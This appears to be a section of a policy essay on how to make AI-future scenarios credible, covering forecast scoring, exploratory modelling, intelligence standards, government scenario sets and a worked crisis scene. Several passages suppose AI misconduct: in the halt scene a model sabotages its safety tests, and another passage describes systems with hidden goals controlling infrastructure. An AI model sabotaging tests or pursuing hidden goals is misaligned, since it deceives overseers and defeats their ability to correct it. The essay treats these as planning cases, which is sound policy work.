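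Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. Providence (2016), reviewing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives the example of whether Brazil will become a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Lower scores are better. If Brazil did become a member, a forecast of 95 per cent would score 0.0025, only slightly better than the 0.01 for a forecast of 90 per cent. A forecast of 5 per cent would score about 0.90, against 0.81 for a forecast of 10 per cent. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating, so they do best to report what they believe.

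One result proves little, because if the true chance of the law was 20 per cent, the forecaster who said 70 would still have come out ahead one time in five. Over five independent claims of this kind, the worse forecaster would come out ahead only about 6 per cent of the time. A scenario with a dozen dated political probabilities could therefore provide some evidence of its authors' judgement, but *AI 2027* had none.

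### What forecasters have said about AI policy

Few public forecasts of AI policy have tested forecasters much. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would enact a law that substantively regulated AI before 1 January 2026. To count, a bill had to pass both chambers, contain provisions explicitly regulating AI, and be signed by the President or enacted over his veto. With 26 days left, the Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 1 per cent and one participant's July forecast of 5 per cent.

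Congress had passed no general AI law when the year ended. If the question resolved as "no", the crowd's last forecast scores 0.0001 and the participant's scores 0.0025. Both scores are excellent, but anyone who said 2 per cent simply because Congress passes few bills would also have done very well, with 0.0004. As in Tetlock's Phoenix problem, how a forecast compares with a simple rule matters more than its score.

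Other predictions can't be scored at all, such as Morse's prediction that the full D.C. Circuit will "probably" take up Anthropic's case. Questions with a number, a deadline and a real chance of going either way would be more useful. Will the court agree to rehear the case by the end of March 2027? Will the government's power to compel companies under the Defense Production Act be in force in November 2027? Will a leading company announce a training pause longer than 30 days?

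Prediction markets can also provide such numbers. Traders buy a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent. But a market on an obscure committee vote may have very few traders, and some may work at the company concerned. Expert panels know more about procedure, but they should state separately what they expect and what they would like to happen.

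Forecasts also become less reliable over longer horizons. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, so a probability for what the White House will do next spring deserves more trust than one for what it will do in the 2030s, even from the same forecaster.

### Looking for failures instead of probabilities

When no one has a good basis for assigning a probability to a decision, analysts can use exploratory modelling, which doesn't require one. Its best-known form is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s. The analyst starts with a policy, tests it under many combinations of assumptions, and looks for the conditions in which it fails, then changes the policy and tests it again.

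A small version for the halt example needs only a spreadsheet. Each of the five delays already set out for a halt order, from detecting the sabotage to litigation, takes its short, original or long value, and AI capability doubles every 60, 120 or 240 days. That makes 3⁶, or 729, combinations. The policy counts as a failure if capability more than quadruples before the halt takes full effect.

| Policy | Combinations | Failures |
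|---|---|---|
| Rely on whatever legal authority exists | 729 | 71% |
| Pass a standby law, so that finding authority takes a day | 243 | 55% |
| Standby law, plus a practised shutdown that takes a day | 81 | 40% |

The first policy fails in 97 per cent of the combinations where the government has to wait for a new law, so that is the first weakness to fix. With both improvements, the policy never fails if detection takes no more than 30 days, the issue reaches the President within 45 days and litigation adds no more than 30 days, even when capability doubles every 60 days. The remaining causes of failure are late detection, delays in reaching the President and long suspensions by judges, so the next improvement to test might be a legal duty to report sabotage within a week.

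When dozens of factors are uncertain, analysts use search programs to find the combinations of conditions where failures cluster. They can also choose warning signs in advance. For instance, if tests showed capability doubling every 60 days, the government could switch to a rule under which work stops automatically while the President decides.

The 71 per cent is not the probability that the policy will fail, because the calculation gives a 399-day wait for a law the same weight as a one-day search, and nobody has shown that the two are equally likely. The method also covers only the possibilities that the analyst includes. For example, none of the 729 combinations includes a company that secretly keeps a copy running.

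Exploratory modelling is more useful than a forecast when experts' probabilities are far apart, past cases are few, and the policy can still change. A senator deciding whether to draft a standby law doesn't need to know if a crisis has a 5 or a 30 per cent chance of happening, because the draft takes little work and removes a failure that appears under almost every assumption. A forecast is more useful when the options have serious downsides and exclude each other. The President, choosing between a halt and the company's plan, has to judge how likely it is that the model is dangerous, and he can't get that from a list of ways each option could go wrong.

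## What would make a scenario credible to policymakers

Policymakers usually have to decide whether to rely on a scenario without being able to rerun its games or rebuild its forecasts. Other fields have studied how people make this kind of judgment.

### What makes advice usable

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) looked at how scientific information reaches decision-makers, using cases such as American water management, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. It found that people tend to use information only if they see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the reader faces and arrives in time. It is credible if it seems to meet technical standards, and legitimate if the process behind it seems fair and took account of the people it affects.

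A serious failure on one of these can cancel the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant to advise, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, participants from developing countries questioned its work because it included so few of their scientists.

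*AI 2027* did very well on salience, since the US Vice President had read it within seven weeks. Its legitimacy is more open to question, because a small American team wrote it, and a Chinese or European official could fairly ask who had spoken for their government.

Cash and colleagues describe what an audience believes, but people can believe a scenario without good reason. Most readers can't check technical work, so they look at who took part and whether those people have been right before. Kokotajlo's early forecast of export controls on chips is a fair reason to take his next forecast seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his account of how a president would treat an oversight committee. The scenario itself has to include the reasons for that account.

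The three qualities can also conflict. Cash and colleagues note that involving decision-makers makes research more relevant but can make it look political. White House staff who helped write a scenario would probably get the procedures right but flatter the President.

### The rules intelligence analysts follow

Intelligence agencies also ask busy officials to rely on judgements they can't check. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the rules for analysis at American agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, issued the directive.

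Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, assess alternative explanations and say when they have changed their minds. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must not shape an assessment to promote a policy. *AI 2040* would break this rule because the same people recommend the plan and forecast its effects. A nonprofit may do both, but its readers need to know which parts are forecasts and which are recommendations.

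The directive also sets a scale for what words such as "likely" mean. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale for Britain. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytical standards.

| US term | Chance | UK term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
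| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Officials in Washington would call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", while officials in London would call it a "realistic possibility", so a scenario written for both should also give the number.

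PHIA prefers to express probability in words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55 per cent would look too exact. It also advises analysts against sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which are very common in scenarios and imply a judgement without making one. In its common standards for analysts, PHIA (2025) asks for judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

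Both countries treat confidence separately from likelihood. A forecaster might estimate an 80 per cent chance that a company obeys a halt order. If that estimate rests on two or three cases, confidence in it is low, and one new case could change it a lot.

An analyst can follow the rules and still be wrong. Experiments have also found that individual raters often disagree about how well a report meets the American standards. The average of several raters' scores is fairly reliable, so one friendly reviewer is not enough to judge whether a report meets them.

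### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the most developed official set of AI scenarios. It updates a 2023 set, for which more than 70 experts helped choose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. Officials discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

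Each scenario in the new set has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical infrastructure.

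None of the five scenarios includes new British government policy. The office left policy out so that departments can add their own and see what changes. Suppose a department wants to test the strongest models before their release. In Augmented Growth, allies share safety standards, so Britain could probably get access to the models. In Take-Off, the United States controls access and developers neglect safety, so Britain might get no access, and the policy would first need a deal with Washington. If the scenarios already assumed British testing, officials couldn't tell what the policy had added.

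Because the scenarios exclude new government intervention, they can't show how Britain would behave. It would be very unusual for a government to do nothing new for four years while AI transformed its economy, and its choices would change what companies and allies did. The Government Office for Science acknowledges part of this when it suggests that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads to government intervention.

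Foreign governments act in these scenarios, but mostly without an explanation of why. In Augmented Growth, for example, the allies agree on safety standards, and a reader who wants that outcome needs to know what persuaded them. The scenarios mainly describe the world in 2030, so they are better for testing a policy than for rehearsing a decision.

The office also declines to estimate how likely each future is. In its key findings, it expects frontier development to stay highly concentrated, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so it evidently considers that scenario less likely than some of the others. A minister who can fund only one programme would want to know how much less likely it is.

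### Treaties as switches

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used a similar method for *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG staff listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 possible combinations. They discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts commented on drafts.

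Two of the nine switches are government decisions, and CFG defines them precisely enough that an outsider could check whether they have happened. The treaty switch is on if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold. But the writer simply turns a switch on and describes the world that follows, without specifying who made the decision, why, or through what procedure.

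The team also makes judgements about institutions when it discards combinations. CFG ruled out an escalating US-China race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority until AI research was automated. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But two governments could still start an expensive race because each misjudged the other.

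CFG also considered a case in which a company crosses a danger threshold in its own safety rules without the required safeguards. CFG left this case out of the final nine, partly because nobody knew whether the company would stop. OpenAI faced much the same choice in August 2026 and paused some of its training.

Outside review improved the result. CFG's first draft had the arms race lead to open conflict. Experts suggested that the two powers might settle into a long, tense rivalry instead, and CFG wrote both endings. CFG kept people from industry out of the expert group to protect its independence, which helps its legitimacy but leaves it with less knowledge of how AI companies make decisions.

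The stories sometimes show governments acting very fast. In one ending, a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks leads the United States, the EU and China to pass matching laws against the open release of powerful models within about the first half of 2028, whereas the EU alone took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Even a good scenario may leave officials unsure what to do. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that scenarios "stay underused because nothing aggregates them" into statements of what a government must be able to do. They cite *AI Scenarios 2030* as one example because it explores possible worlds rather than actions.

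They also criticise planning around the most likely threats. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. The assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which rules out much of what people fear from AI.

One approach borrows from defence planning. It starts with varied scenarios on loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. The next step is to list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. For every scenario, a rater answers yes or no to whether the situation calls for a capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores how much the capability would help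 and how much harm it would do to others.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities and judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of them in advance. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively alter a crisis. Bringing institutions together met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems met it in 32 per cent.

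Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative, because their own small team did the rating and no capability got more than two ratings per scenario. In a full exercise, a rater who covered everything would have to make 1,820 judgements. The approach is still useful for the halt example. The situation calls for the ability to stop work on a private model while keeping it available for tests, which no agency could improvise and nothing else could replace. A government can start building that capability without agreeing on how likely the crisis is. But the list covers only what a government could do, and scenario writers still have to forecast whether the President would do it.

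### How climate researchers handled the same problem

Climate researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI forecasters have. Their models calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, and critics complained that this might require a weak government to transform its economy in ten years. The models balanced costs and emissions but did not account for whether a ministry could enforce the rules.

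*A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that anyone can apply to a finished scenario. The check uses 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional difficulty, each with thresholds based on past data and earlier research. The institutional indicator compares how well a region is governed with how fast the scenario cuts its emissions. Concern is high if the region scores below 0.6 on a 0-to-1 governance scale and has to cut emissions per person by more than 20 per cent in a decade.

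Institutions were the biggest source of concern, well ahead of technology, when the check was applied to scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. Concern about institutions was modest for rich countries and much greater for Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and the former Soviet region.

Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, built institutional limits into eight models. They capped carbon prices and the speed of emission cuts according to each region's governance, using past reductions in sulphur dioxide pollution as a guide. In the most ambitious scenarios, these limits lowered the chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50 per cent to between 5 and 45 per cent, depending on the model and the assumptions.

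The limits also shifted more of the burden to the best-governed countries, where most models needed carbon prices two to three times as high to meet a fixed target. An AI scenario should show the same kind of shift. If Congress can't legislate in time, the President or the companies have to do more, and the writer has to explain why they would.

There are good objections to this work. The governance scores come from World Bank indicators that rely heavily on surveys and expert opinion, and one score can't distinguish a government that is unable to act from one that is unwilling. Institutions can also improve, and the models don't let early success make later emissions cuts easier. Bertram and colleagues note that prominent earlier research concluded that every country had to start cutting emissions together in 2010 to stay below 2°C. That didn't happen, but faster progress in clean technology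 kept the target within reach.

Brutschin and colleagues treat a high rating as a concern to examine rather than a final judgment. The IAMC, the consortium of groups that build these models, likewise marks scenarios as "ok", "medium" or "high" concern and says that crossing a threshold is "not strictly impossible".

AI researchers have far less data, but they can do a rough version by hand. In the table, concern is low if the same kind of institution has done something similar just as quickly, medium if the record is mixed, and high if institutions in the closest cases acted differently or more slowly.

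| What the scenario needs | Closest real case | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| A department makes one company cut off a model within days | Export order on Anthropic, obeyed the same night | Low |
| A company pauses part of its training for two weeks | OpenAI, August 2026 | Low |
| Congress passes a detailed AI law within two months of a crisis | PATRIOT Act, 45 days; Dodd-Frank, 674 days | Medium |
| The US, the EU and China pass matching AI laws in about six months | EU AI Act, 1,198 days for the EU alone | High |
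| Five companies give up most of their computing power without suing | Anthropic sued over a much smaller loss | High |

### Eight standards for a decision point

A scenario can't document every choice, but it should meet these standards for the few decisions that determine its ending.

1. Name the decider and the legal authority. Readers can then look up whether the power covers the order.
2. State the decider's motive before the decision comes up. Otherwise the writer can invent one to suit the plot, which the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny won't necessarily catch.
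3. Compare the timing with past cases, separately for making the decision and carrying it out. Officials often decide in days and need months to finish the job.
4. Include at least one person or body who could block or delay the decision, and show what they do. Writers too easily let the losers consent.
5. List the alternatives with probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. A story with one outcome hides how close the choice was.
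6. Mark each important assumption as a forecast or a wish. A policymaker needs to know what will happen only if someone makes it happen.
7. Get reviews from several people who have held the job, and publish their objections. They know procedures that outsiders miss, though they may also defend their old institution. RAND's games show that some current and former officials will give up two hours for this kind of work.
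8. Include claims that a stranger could score later, for instance with the Brier score. A record of past forecasts is one of the few things that lets readers compare authors.

### The halt decision, written out

Here is the halt example as a scenario might tell it.

> On Monday 6 March 2028, the company tells the White House that its strongest model has sabotaged safety tests. A newspaper will publish the safety team's memo on Thursday. The President has promised all year to stay ahead of China, and he does not want the blame if the model does harm. On Wednesday the Commerce Secretary proposes an order under the Defense Production Act that would allow only testing. The Attorney General warns that no president has used the act to stop research, and that the company will sue. The Defense Secretary, whose staff use the model every day, wants no order. On Thursday the company announces a two-week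 pause in its main training run. On Sunday the President accepts the pause on the condition that federal inspectors see the logs and the Commerce Secretary decides when training resumes. The chief executive agrees on Monday because the President could still sign the draft order. The head of safety learns the terms from the newspaper. The inspectors arrive on 20 March, with three days of the pause left, and ask for another month.

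The notes to this scene would first cover the President's authority. He makes the decision, but he relies on a voluntary agreement and the threat of an order. OpenAI similarly limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. The President takes six days, about as long as the Pentagon took to act against Anthropic. The inspectors' timetable has much weaker support, since the closest precedent is a six-day visit that METR made, with the company's permission, to investigate an incident. The threat of a lawsuit blocks the testing-only order.

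The notes would then give the alternatives, here with illustrative probabilities.

| Outcome by 13 March | Chance |
|---|---|
| Company's plan, with federal inspectors | 55% |
| Company's plan, without inspectors | 13% |
| Order allowing testing only | 14% |
| Order stopping all work | 8% |
| No decision yet | 10% |

The chance that a formal order of either kind is issued is 22 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the American scale. If a judge would suspend such an order 40 per cent of the time, the chance that one is issued and stays in force is about 13 per cent. Confidence in these figures is low because they rest on a handful of cases from one year.

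Two of the assumptions are forecasts that the Defense Production Act's power to compel companies will be in force in March 2028 and that the company would rather accept inspectors than fight. If the power has lapsed, the threat is much weaker and the 55 per cent estimate should fall. A third assumption, that the inspectors can tell whether every copy covered by the pause has stopped, is wishful because no agency has yet shown it can do this.

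Suppose the first draft had the inspectors arrive on 14 March, and a former Commerce official objected that nobody could find and clear suitable people overnight. In response, the writer moved the date to 20 March. The notes should report the objection and the change, along with any objection the writer rejected.

The crisis may never happen, in which case nobody can score the table. The writer should therefore add claims about the scene's assumptions that can be checked earlier. These might include an 80 per cent chance that the power to compel companies is in force on 31 December 2027, and a 10 per cent chance that a federal agency has announced an exercise in shutting down a company's AI model by the same date. If the power is not in force by then, readers will know before March that the scene needs rewriting.

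### What the standards cost

The notes are much longer than the scene. In a story with dozens of government decisions, notes this long for every decision would fill a book that few officials would read. *AI 2027* would have needed full notes for perhaps three decisions: the October vote, the merger of the rivals' computing power and the refusal of a treaty. Those notes could have gone in a sixth research supplement.

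People also tend to trust numbers more than they should. Nobody can tell a 55 per cent chance of inspectors from a 45 per cent one, and a minister may remember the figure but forget that confidence in it was low. Giving a range helps, and the writer should say whether the advice would change within it.

Relying on past cases is riskier for AI, which may have no precedent. In May 2026, a careful reviewer would have rated the June export order a high concern, because no department had ever cut off an AI model for every foreigner. OpenAI's August pause was also the first of its kind. A rule against unprecedented decisions would have excluded both. Instead, when a decision is rated a high concern, the writer should have to explain what is different this time. Writers who ignore past cases altogether usually choose dates to suit the plot.

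The most serious drawback may be the loss of vividness. People read *AI 2027* because it is a gripping story, and a scenario that nobody reads has no salience, however well it meets the other standards. Keeping the story and the notes apart solves only part of this problem, because people repeat the story without the notes, as they did with the date in the title of *AI 2027*. The most important doubts therefore belong in the story. For example, the Attorney General could tell the President that the order has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in court, and the President could ask what happens if it doesn't.
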